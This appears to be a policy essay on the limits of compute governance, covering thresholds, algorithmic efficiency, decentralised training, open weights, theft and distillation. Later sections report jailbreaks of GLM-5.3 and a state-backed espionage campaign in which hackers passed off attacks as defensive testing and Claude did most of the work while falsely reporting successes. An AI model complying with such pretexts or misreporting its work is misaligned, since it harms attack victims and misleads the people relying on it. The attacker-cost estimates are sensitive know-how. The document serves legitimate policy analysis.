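Counting chips has proved harder than the 2024 argument suggests. There is no official world total, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates one from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. For Nvidia, the method takes data centre revenue, subtracts networking equipment, software and cloud services, and converts the rest into chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The difference of 4 million is equivalent to 200 clusters of 20,000 chips.

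Errors for a single site are smaller but still matter. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lowered the estimate for Huawei's Horinger complex from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The correction is modest for a site that large, but the difference of 8,000 is 40% of a 20,000-chip cluster.

An observer also can't infer a site's compute directly from its power supply. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has twice as much compute and needs no more power, because it uses different chips. An inspector who can enter a site and read the labels can determine its compute much more easily.

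Suppose the inspector knows exactly which chips are there. A compute threshold also requires knowing what the chips did, and reinforcement learning has made this harder to define. In this stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training. The rule of thumb from earlier, with invented token counts, shows how much can depend on whether it counts. Take a model with 500 billion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens in pretraining, then writes 40 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a tenth of them:

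- Pretraining: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP
- Writing the attempts: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^25 FLOP
- Learning from a tenth of them: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP with the attempts and 7.2 × 10^25 without them, so a threshold of 10^26 covers the developer only if the attempts count. Legislators can settle the definition, but an inspector must then distinguish this inference from the inference that serves customers, which may run on the same chips. Heim and colleagues suggest looking at internet traffic, because serving customers needs a constant flow of it and training doesn't. That test could identify the chips that serve customers, but it would help much less in distinguishing a training run from developers' private experiments.

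Heim says that cloud companies see how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, but not what the chips are doing. This is why Netflix is willing to rent computers from Amazon, a competitor in video streaming.

Excludability has held up better, though a government can cut off a chip only if it owns the chip or has leverage over the owner. It has little leverage over the foreign owners of millions of existing chips. But the stock has been growing so fast that control of new chips matters a lot. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so an actor who could buy nothing that year ended it with a third of its former share. This effect weakens as growth slows. The capacity added each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

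### The same limit for vaccines and weapons

All four properties describe physical equipment, not what people intend to do with it. A chip multiplies numbers the same way whether its owner is training a model to design vaccines or weapons. A limit on compute applies regardless of intent, so it can bind a terrorist group but would also stop a university hospital that needed as many chips. Sastry and colleagues concede that no mechanism can distinguish "good AI" from "bad AI", and they call compute governance a blunt tool.

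They reply that governments should use compute controls rarely, leaving consumer hardware and small projects alone and controlling only industrial-scale AI computing. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules for them would not affect most people. Governments should also reserve compute controls for harms that they must prevent in advance. For most harms, they can let useful work go ahead and impose fines or damages if something goes wrong. That approach fails if the harm is so large that nobody could pay for it, as with an engineered pandemic.

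Limiting controls to the largest projects exempts most harmless ones, but only temporarily. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues could say that only large companies would operate at 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded start-up can now afford a run of that size, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. But if governments keep raising them, models that once seemed dangerous enough to control will no longer be covered.

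The reply also does little to address the example of the vaccine and the weapon. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. If biological design needs no more than that, a rule for very large runs misses both projects. Biden's executive order addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. A threshold that low is more likely to catch the weapons designer, but it also catches the vaccine designer, so the original objection still applies.

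A better answer is to leave the judgement to people and use compute only to enforce it. A developer would apply for permission to use a large cluster, an agency would examine its plans and safety tests, and a developer without permission would get no chips. The Asterisk essay says such a regime "is only as good as the standards it enforces". Everyone would need permission, but the agency would again have to judge what each applicant intends, and a malicious applicant will lie. The agency would also hold great power. Sastry and colleagues warn of regulatory capture and abuse, and note that anyone with a veto over training runs could block useful ones too.

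To judge well, the agency would need to know a lot about each project, and developers have good reasons to withhold that information. Bernabei and colleagues expect some companies to resist monitoring built into chips, much as Apple fought the FBI's demand in 2016 for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. They would limit the monitoring to a few facts, such as whether a training run passed a threshold, and exclude the training data. This would protect trade secrets and privacy, but it would also deny the agency the best evidence of whether a model was learning to make vaccines or weapons.

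Allocation suffers less from this problem, because a government that gives compute to vaccine researchers can ask them what they are doing and doesn't have to find every weapons project first. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments use the compute they control to defend society against harmful uses of compute they can't control. That would not stop anyone from building a weapon, but it could give vaccine researchers a head start.

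## How much computation a dangerous capability needs

A head start is useful only if attackers take a while to catch up, which depends on how much computation is needed to train a dangerous model. Legislators have chosen figures for this amount, but the figures are quickly becoming outdated.

### What the thresholds trigger and whom they miss

A government that fears AI-designed viruses would ideally regulate the models that can design them. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. They do know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, so a compute threshold can prompt checks at that stage.

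Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describe most of the thresholds that legislators have chosen:

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
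| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency duties, incident reports, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | From January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training runs, security and risk management | Revoked |

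None of these rules forbids a training run, though the EU's come closest. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Many strong models fall below some or all of the thresholds. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's estimates, which Rahman cites, are 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. By these figures, GPT-5 crossed the European threshold but neither of the American states' thresholds, and DeepSeek-V3 crossed none of them. OpenAI may still come under SB 53 because of a larger model, but a company whose largest training run was the size of GPT-5's would have no obligations under that law, however capable the resulting model was.

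The American order also told cloud companies to report only clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, although 20,000 H100s can complete a 10^26-operation run in under seven months. Every threshold also depends on developers reporting their training compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking those reports.

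### How fast the requirement falls

Legislators could fix some of these gaps with better drafting. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, which is a harder problem. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence, uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better data.

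The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to data on language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared two families of open models and found a similar rate of 3.5-fold a year.

Studies of newer models tend to find faster declines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used a simple method to study models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of about a dozen scores on a composite of ten benchmarks, the author picked out each model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and fitted a line through these models. The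 median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects a 20-fold decline over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

An interval that wide suggests the method is unreliable. The line fell twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at another, because each line runs through only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, had the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one-month gain to a year would give a 244-million-fold improvement. The study's main method gave a sixfold improvement a year, and its direct comparisons centred on tenfold, with a range from twofold to 400-fold.

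The high figures may be too high. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models use more compute on each answer. The same critic's forecast for the following year still implied a 13-fold fall in the training compute needed for a fixed score. The low figures have problems too. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining and assumed in their model that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

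Epoch AI's best guess, including later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates in October and got about 2.5-fold. But that figure mainly measures how quickly *running* a model at a fixed level of capability gets cheaper, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

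The rate that matters for compute control is how fast a follower can reach a capability that somebody else has already demonstrated, which is what MIRI tried to measure. There are reasons to expect this rate to be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier. The follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Threefold a year therefore looks like an optimistic assumption for a safeguard, and tenfold looks like a reasonable one to plan for.

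### Do small actors benefit as much?

A study from MIT is somewhat reassuring. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent innovations from small Transformer models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year, and attributed most of the gain to two changes that help mainly in large runs.

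If that is right, large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones have. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold. But one H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in well under a minute. The study's "2023 scale" is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which eight H100s would reach in about two months, so even an individual with a rented server counts as a large developer by this measure.

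The study also extrapolates far beyond its experiments, which stopped below 10^18 FLOP, and it did not test improvements in data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, compared the models and datasets of 2019 with more recent ones. On a naive reading of its results, better data explains most of the progress in that period. A small group can use carefully filtered data as soon as someone publishes it.

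### From 10^26 to 10^24

Suppose that some dangerous capability needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP today, and that the requirement falls by a constant factor *r* each year. The time until a smaller run of *C* operations is enough is

*t* = log(10^26 ÷ *C*) ÷ log(*r*)

For *C* = 10^24, the requirement has to fall 100-fold. If it falls threefold a year, that takes log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years, and if it falls tenfold a year, it takes two years. The last column of the table applies the formula to the lone individual, whose eight H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^22 operations in a year at 30% utilisation.

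| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until eight H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 20× (MIRI's expectation) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The criminal or terrorist group with a thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, instead of the 11 years it would have needed for the original run. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost drops from $190 million to $1.9 million. Chip performance per dollar also grows 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which would bring the cost below $900,000 after two years if rental prices fell to match.

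*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ever smaller clusters. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governing compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

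A constant rate is a simplification, and the savings could grow faster or slower than it implies. AI systems now do part of the research that produces these savings. Tadepalli modelled whether that could set off a self-sustaining acceleration even if nobody added compute, and it did in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are so uncertain. If such an acceleration happened, the figures the table gives for later years would be reached sooner.

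On the other hand, if the best ideas pay off only in large runs, then limiting large runs would slow the discovery of new ideas, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Compute control would then stay effective for longer, but only if it restrained the leading developers. Keeping chips from terrorists does not slow the research at OpenAI or DeepSeek that lets terrorists do more with the chips they have.

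### Who gets there first, and who gets there later

Cheaper training doesn't simply help the weak catch up with the strong. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*))

Here *f*_h converts dollars into operations, and improves as chips do. *f*_a converts operations into performance, and improves with algorithms. When either improves, the same performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps whoever has the most money.

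If a leader has 10^26 FLOP and a follower has 10^24, a tenfold improvement in algorithms lets the follower do what used to take 10^25 and the leader do what used to take 10^27. The follower is still 100-fold behind. In practice the gap tends to widen, because leaders also keep spending more on compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

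Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the models of a few big spenders, whom governments can watch, and reach everyone else some years later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large compute users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

A follower who remains 100-fold behind the leader is at a disadvantage in selling chatbots, because customers prefer the better one. But a model good enough to help someone make a pandemic virus stays good enough, no matter how far ahead the leader moves. Compute control can therefore only delay such a capability from reaching the wrong hands.

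Whether the time is enough depends on what defenders can do with it. Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about software, since developers can use the leader's model to find security holes and fix them before weaker models are able to exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, which may greatly favour the attacker. Building a vaccine factory or introducing a new ventilation standard also takes much longer than patching software.

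Under the formula, a longer delay would require governments to block smaller runs. Suppose defenders need five years after a capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP. If the computation required falls threefold a year, it will fall 243-fold over that period, and governments would have to keep malicious groups from performing runs of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A hundred H100s could perform such a run in 160 days, and denying a criminal group that many high-end chips for that long is difficult but not absurd. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the limit would be 10^21 FLOP, which no government could enforce because a single H100 can perform that much computation in 39 days.

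So a five-year delay is plausible under the lowest estimates but not under the middle ones. A year or two is more realistic, and it helps only if the first developer notices the capability and tells somebody. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make large developers test for dangerous capabilities, and to set up channels for sharing the results.

### Small biological models

The calculation so far assumes that the capability starts at 10^26 FLOP, but some capabilities start much lower. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its Evo 2 model on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The model has 40 billion weights, so by the six-operations rule the run took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold. A thousand H100s could repeat the run in about three months. In September 2025, researchers at the institute and at Stanford University described using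 Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested around 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

Bacteriophages don't infect people, and the developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The researchers also needed a laboratory and considerable skill. But compute is hardly an obstacle for an expert, and a model like this helps experts far more than it helps malicious amateurs, who would get more use out of a general chatbot that explains each step.

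The revoked American order had the only biological threshold in the table. Restoring it would help with disclosure by honest laboratories, but it would be weak as an enforceable limit from the start, because eight H100s can complete a training run of 10^23 operations in about 16 months. Safeguards for specialised biological tools probably have to be applied elsewhere, such as to the training data or at the companies that synthesise DNA.

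### Spending the compute later

A developer can also move computation from training to inference. The model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers from which the user picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics tests as conventional models with roughly ten times the training compute.

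The EU's threshold counts only the computation used in training, as did the American order's. A developer that trains a model just below the threshold and then uses a great deal of computation on each answer faces no extra obligations for doing so.

A single dangerous question takes too little inference for governments to use it as a bottleneck. If a model with 500 billion weights makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it performs 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 10^19 operations. Eight H100s need about 70 minutes for that at 30% utilisation, or several hours if memory slows them down, as it often does. Picking out the right attempt may be harder. A hacker can try each piece of attack code on a test machine, but somebody with a thousand designs for a virus has to make and test them.

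By contrast, an attacker who wants thousands of AI agents probing computer networks around the clock needs thousands of chips, and probably has to rent them from a company that can cut off the service. Controlling inference compute therefore helps somewhat against harms that require scale, but this advantage is shrinking too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

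### Training without a large data centre

Compute control also assumes that a large training run needs a large, visible cluster. Chips in a modern data centre exchange data at 400 gigabits a second or more, while a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if every update were shared over such home connections.

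Researchers have found ways around this. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Other techniques compress what the sites send. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, used two of these methods. They worked independently for 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for seven minutes. Covenant-72B, a larger project released in 2026, spent 94.5% of its time computing, according to Rahman.

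These runs are still small. By the end of 2025, the largest that Epoch AI knew of had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used nearly 10^27 FLOP, more than 1,500 times as much as the largest of these runs.

However, decentralised training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the hard part is assembling enough chips. At its peak, the biggest volunteer computing project in history, a network for simulating proteins, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Training also becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. In Rahman's simulations, which limit each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, the hardware costs $31 million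 for a 10^25 FLOP run and $3.8 billion for a 10^26 FLOP run.

So a secret, scattered run at the frontier looks out of reach for anyone but a state or a giant company. But matching a capability that already exists could take far less compute. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a decentralised run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP can match what took 10^26 FLOP a little over two years earlier, before counting the losses from spreading the work. Decentralised projects would matter once they reached whatever level of capability turns out to be dangerous, even if they never caught up with GPT-6 Astra.

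### Revising the thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds can be changed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should have the power to do this quickly, and cites the EU as a model. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, without sending a new law through the full parliament.

The European experience so far isn't encouraging. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although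 tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold.

It's also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall, because that depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models should rise with the frontier, fivefold a year, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should fall by a factor of three or ten each year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^26 for the first purpose and between 10^23 and 10^24 for the second, so a single threshold can't serve both. The French and German request makes sense for the first purpose but would be a mistake for the second.

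A legislature could set two thresholds, a high one for intensive testing and a low one for simple registration. The low one would soon cover universities and small companies, a burden that compute thresholds were supposed to avoid. At least one draft treaty would impose that burden, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

The first appearance of a capability is still visible, because the few companies that reach it first own enormous data centres. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect this to last: ideas that help only at scale look unremarkable in small experiments, so a small group is less likely to discover them.

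This argument is more persuasive about the companies than about their individual training runs. A regulator that examined only runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. It would do better to select companies by their total compute and test every model they train.

The tests would have to include models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that outsiders look for large models by checking new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. These checks miss any model that a company uses only in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's rules may cover such models anyway, though *Beyond Training* treats exemptions for internal use as a complication. If the compute needed to match a model falls tenfold each year, and a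 developer uses a new model privately for six months before anyone outside tests it, that compute will have fallen by two-thirds by the time of the test.

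## Capabilities that spread without a large training run

All these delays apply to a follower who has to train a model. Someone who gets hold of a model that another company has already trained can avoid them and needs only enough compute to run it.

That is very little. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 320 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it fits on a server with eight H100s. Suppose the owner of such a server directs the model to attack a computer network and lets it process 100 million tokens, the limit that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets in its simulated attacks. At two operations per weight for each token, the attempt takes roughly

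2 × (3.2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP

The server needs about seven and a half hours for that at 30% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 1.6 million times as much computation. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of this length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's older GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the same attack.

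So a malicious actor's main problem is getting access to a capable model, and there are several ways to do that.

### Downloading the weights

The easiest way to get a capability without a large training run is to download a model that someone else has released, which is legal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits independently from start to finish, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that anyone could now download GLM-5.3, a model with strong capabilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

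Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have reached similar conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2, the model's predecessor, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

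Even when a downloadable model refuses requests, people who hold the weights can remove its safety training. The developer can't monitor them, close their accounts or withdraw the model, and AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, as a precaution, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

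*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the overall lag between open-weight and closed models at about three months. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity is about twice as long, as Barry reported in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that figure. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171.

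Part of the difference comes from the dates. GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months when Epoch AI measured the lag. On the day of its release, the same method would have given a lag of four or five months. Epoch AI could not include Kimi K3.1 Pro because it was not out yet.

The rest comes from what the tests measure, since a model can nearly catch up in general and still be poor at hacking. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the frontier at release, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind on hacking. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit. The most cyber-capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The leading American developers had made unusually large gains in this area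 in April, and open developers had not yet matched them.

Both figures may understate the true lag because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release one. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones, which developers can prepare for. The lag shows no clear trend. AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of that newer range.

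Even ten months is short compared with the two years or so that a group with a thousand H100s might have to wait until training needs little enough compute for its chips. With open weights, the group waits for someone else to release a model and then needs only eight of those chips.

Governments could try to stop developers from publishing model weights, but they would have to persuade many companies in more than one country. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of their highly capable models. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open model.

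Chip shortages may even encourage developers to publish their models' weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. If export controls keep Chinese developers short of chips, the controls give them another reason to publish.

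### Stealing the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can still lose them. A 500-gigabyte file takes about 67 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The best-documented cases are leaks by people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta had spent about a million chip-hours training the largest model. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of a Mistral model.

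Neither company had guarded those weights very closely, so the cases are weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a frontier developer's weights today. Developers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves their servers, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. At ten megabits a second, the same file would take more than four and a half days to copy, which gives a security team much more time to notice.

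A successful theft is worse than an open release in one respect, because the thief gets the best current model without any lag. The developer may even have considered that model too dangerous to sell. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep it secret and run it on the state's own chips. A criminal might sell it, or publish it for anyone to use.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

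Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. The developer of the cheaper model collects questions, has the stronger model answer them, and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without access to the stronger model's weights.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train the smallest LLaMA model for less than $600 in all. In a small blind comparison, they preferred its answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. Researchers at Berkeley later found that models trained this way had learned the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge, so the early results had overstated their abilities.

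Distillation has worked better for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written-out solutions from its large R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model with extensive reinforcement learning, it solved 47%, and the training took much more computation.

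In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, that makes 16 billion tokens of training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on all of it would take

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^10) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

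or just under two days on a thousand H100s. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much the exchanges improved their models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. The technique also has limits. A weak model can't absorb everything a strong one can do, so the follower needs a good model to begin with. Open-weight releases now supply one to anybody.

Compute control does little to stop someone from training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, because the stronger model's owner does most of the computing on its own chips and sells the results. The owner can look for suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but it can't hide the answers, because honest customers pay for them.

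### Using a guarded model through an account

Attackers may not need their own copy of a model. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, and it attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the hackers presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security company, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of it. They broke into a handful of the targets. Claude also falsely reported successes, which slowed the hackers down.

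The hackers needed no advanced chips of their own, so export controls would not have stopped them. Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts, but Z.ai can't monitor or cut off someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3. Companies have since tightened access. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

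Registration probably stops many criminals, as long as they have no good alternative. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that they already had one. He was commenting on a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, which by his reading no longer believe that anyone can reserve powerful hacking tools for benign users. His claim was a little early, since the best open model at the time was still several months behind Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out two months later. Account controls protect the public from a particular capability only until an open model has it too.

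### What compute control can still do

After a release, governments can still influence how many copies of a model someone runs at once. At 30% utilisation, one H100 can produce about 460 tokens a second from a model the size of GLM-5.3. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, the chip can support about nine agents. Real figures vary a lot with the design of the model and the length of its tasks, but the differences between the five actors are much larger than that:

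| Actor | H100-equivalents | Agents at once | What limits on chips can change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer at the frontier | 1,000,000 | 9,300,000 | Little, since it follows the law anyway |
| Careless developer, mid-sized | 100,000 | 930,000 | A licence for its cluster can restrain it |
| Rival state programme, one site | 81,000 | 750,000 | Fewer copies, but outsiders can't switch them off |
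| Criminal or terrorist group | 1,000 | 9,300 | Fewer mass attacks, if cloud companies check customers |
| Lone individual | 8 | 74 | Almost nothing |

Among malicious actors, the limit matters most for those who need to operate at scale, such as a gang that plans to defraud millions of people in individual conversations. The gang could hijack chips instead of renting them, but Heim argues in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that data-centre operators have a good chance of noticing, because they keep their machines busy and stolen computing time slows down somebody else's job.

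The number of copies of a model that each side can run also matters between states. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of it for attack or defense.

Limiting how many copies of a model an attacker can run doesn't help against harms that need only one success. In a controlled experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It built a working exploit for each at a cost of about $1,000. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 pays for eight H100s for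 about two and a half days. After that, the attacker can use the exploit on any number of people without running the model again.

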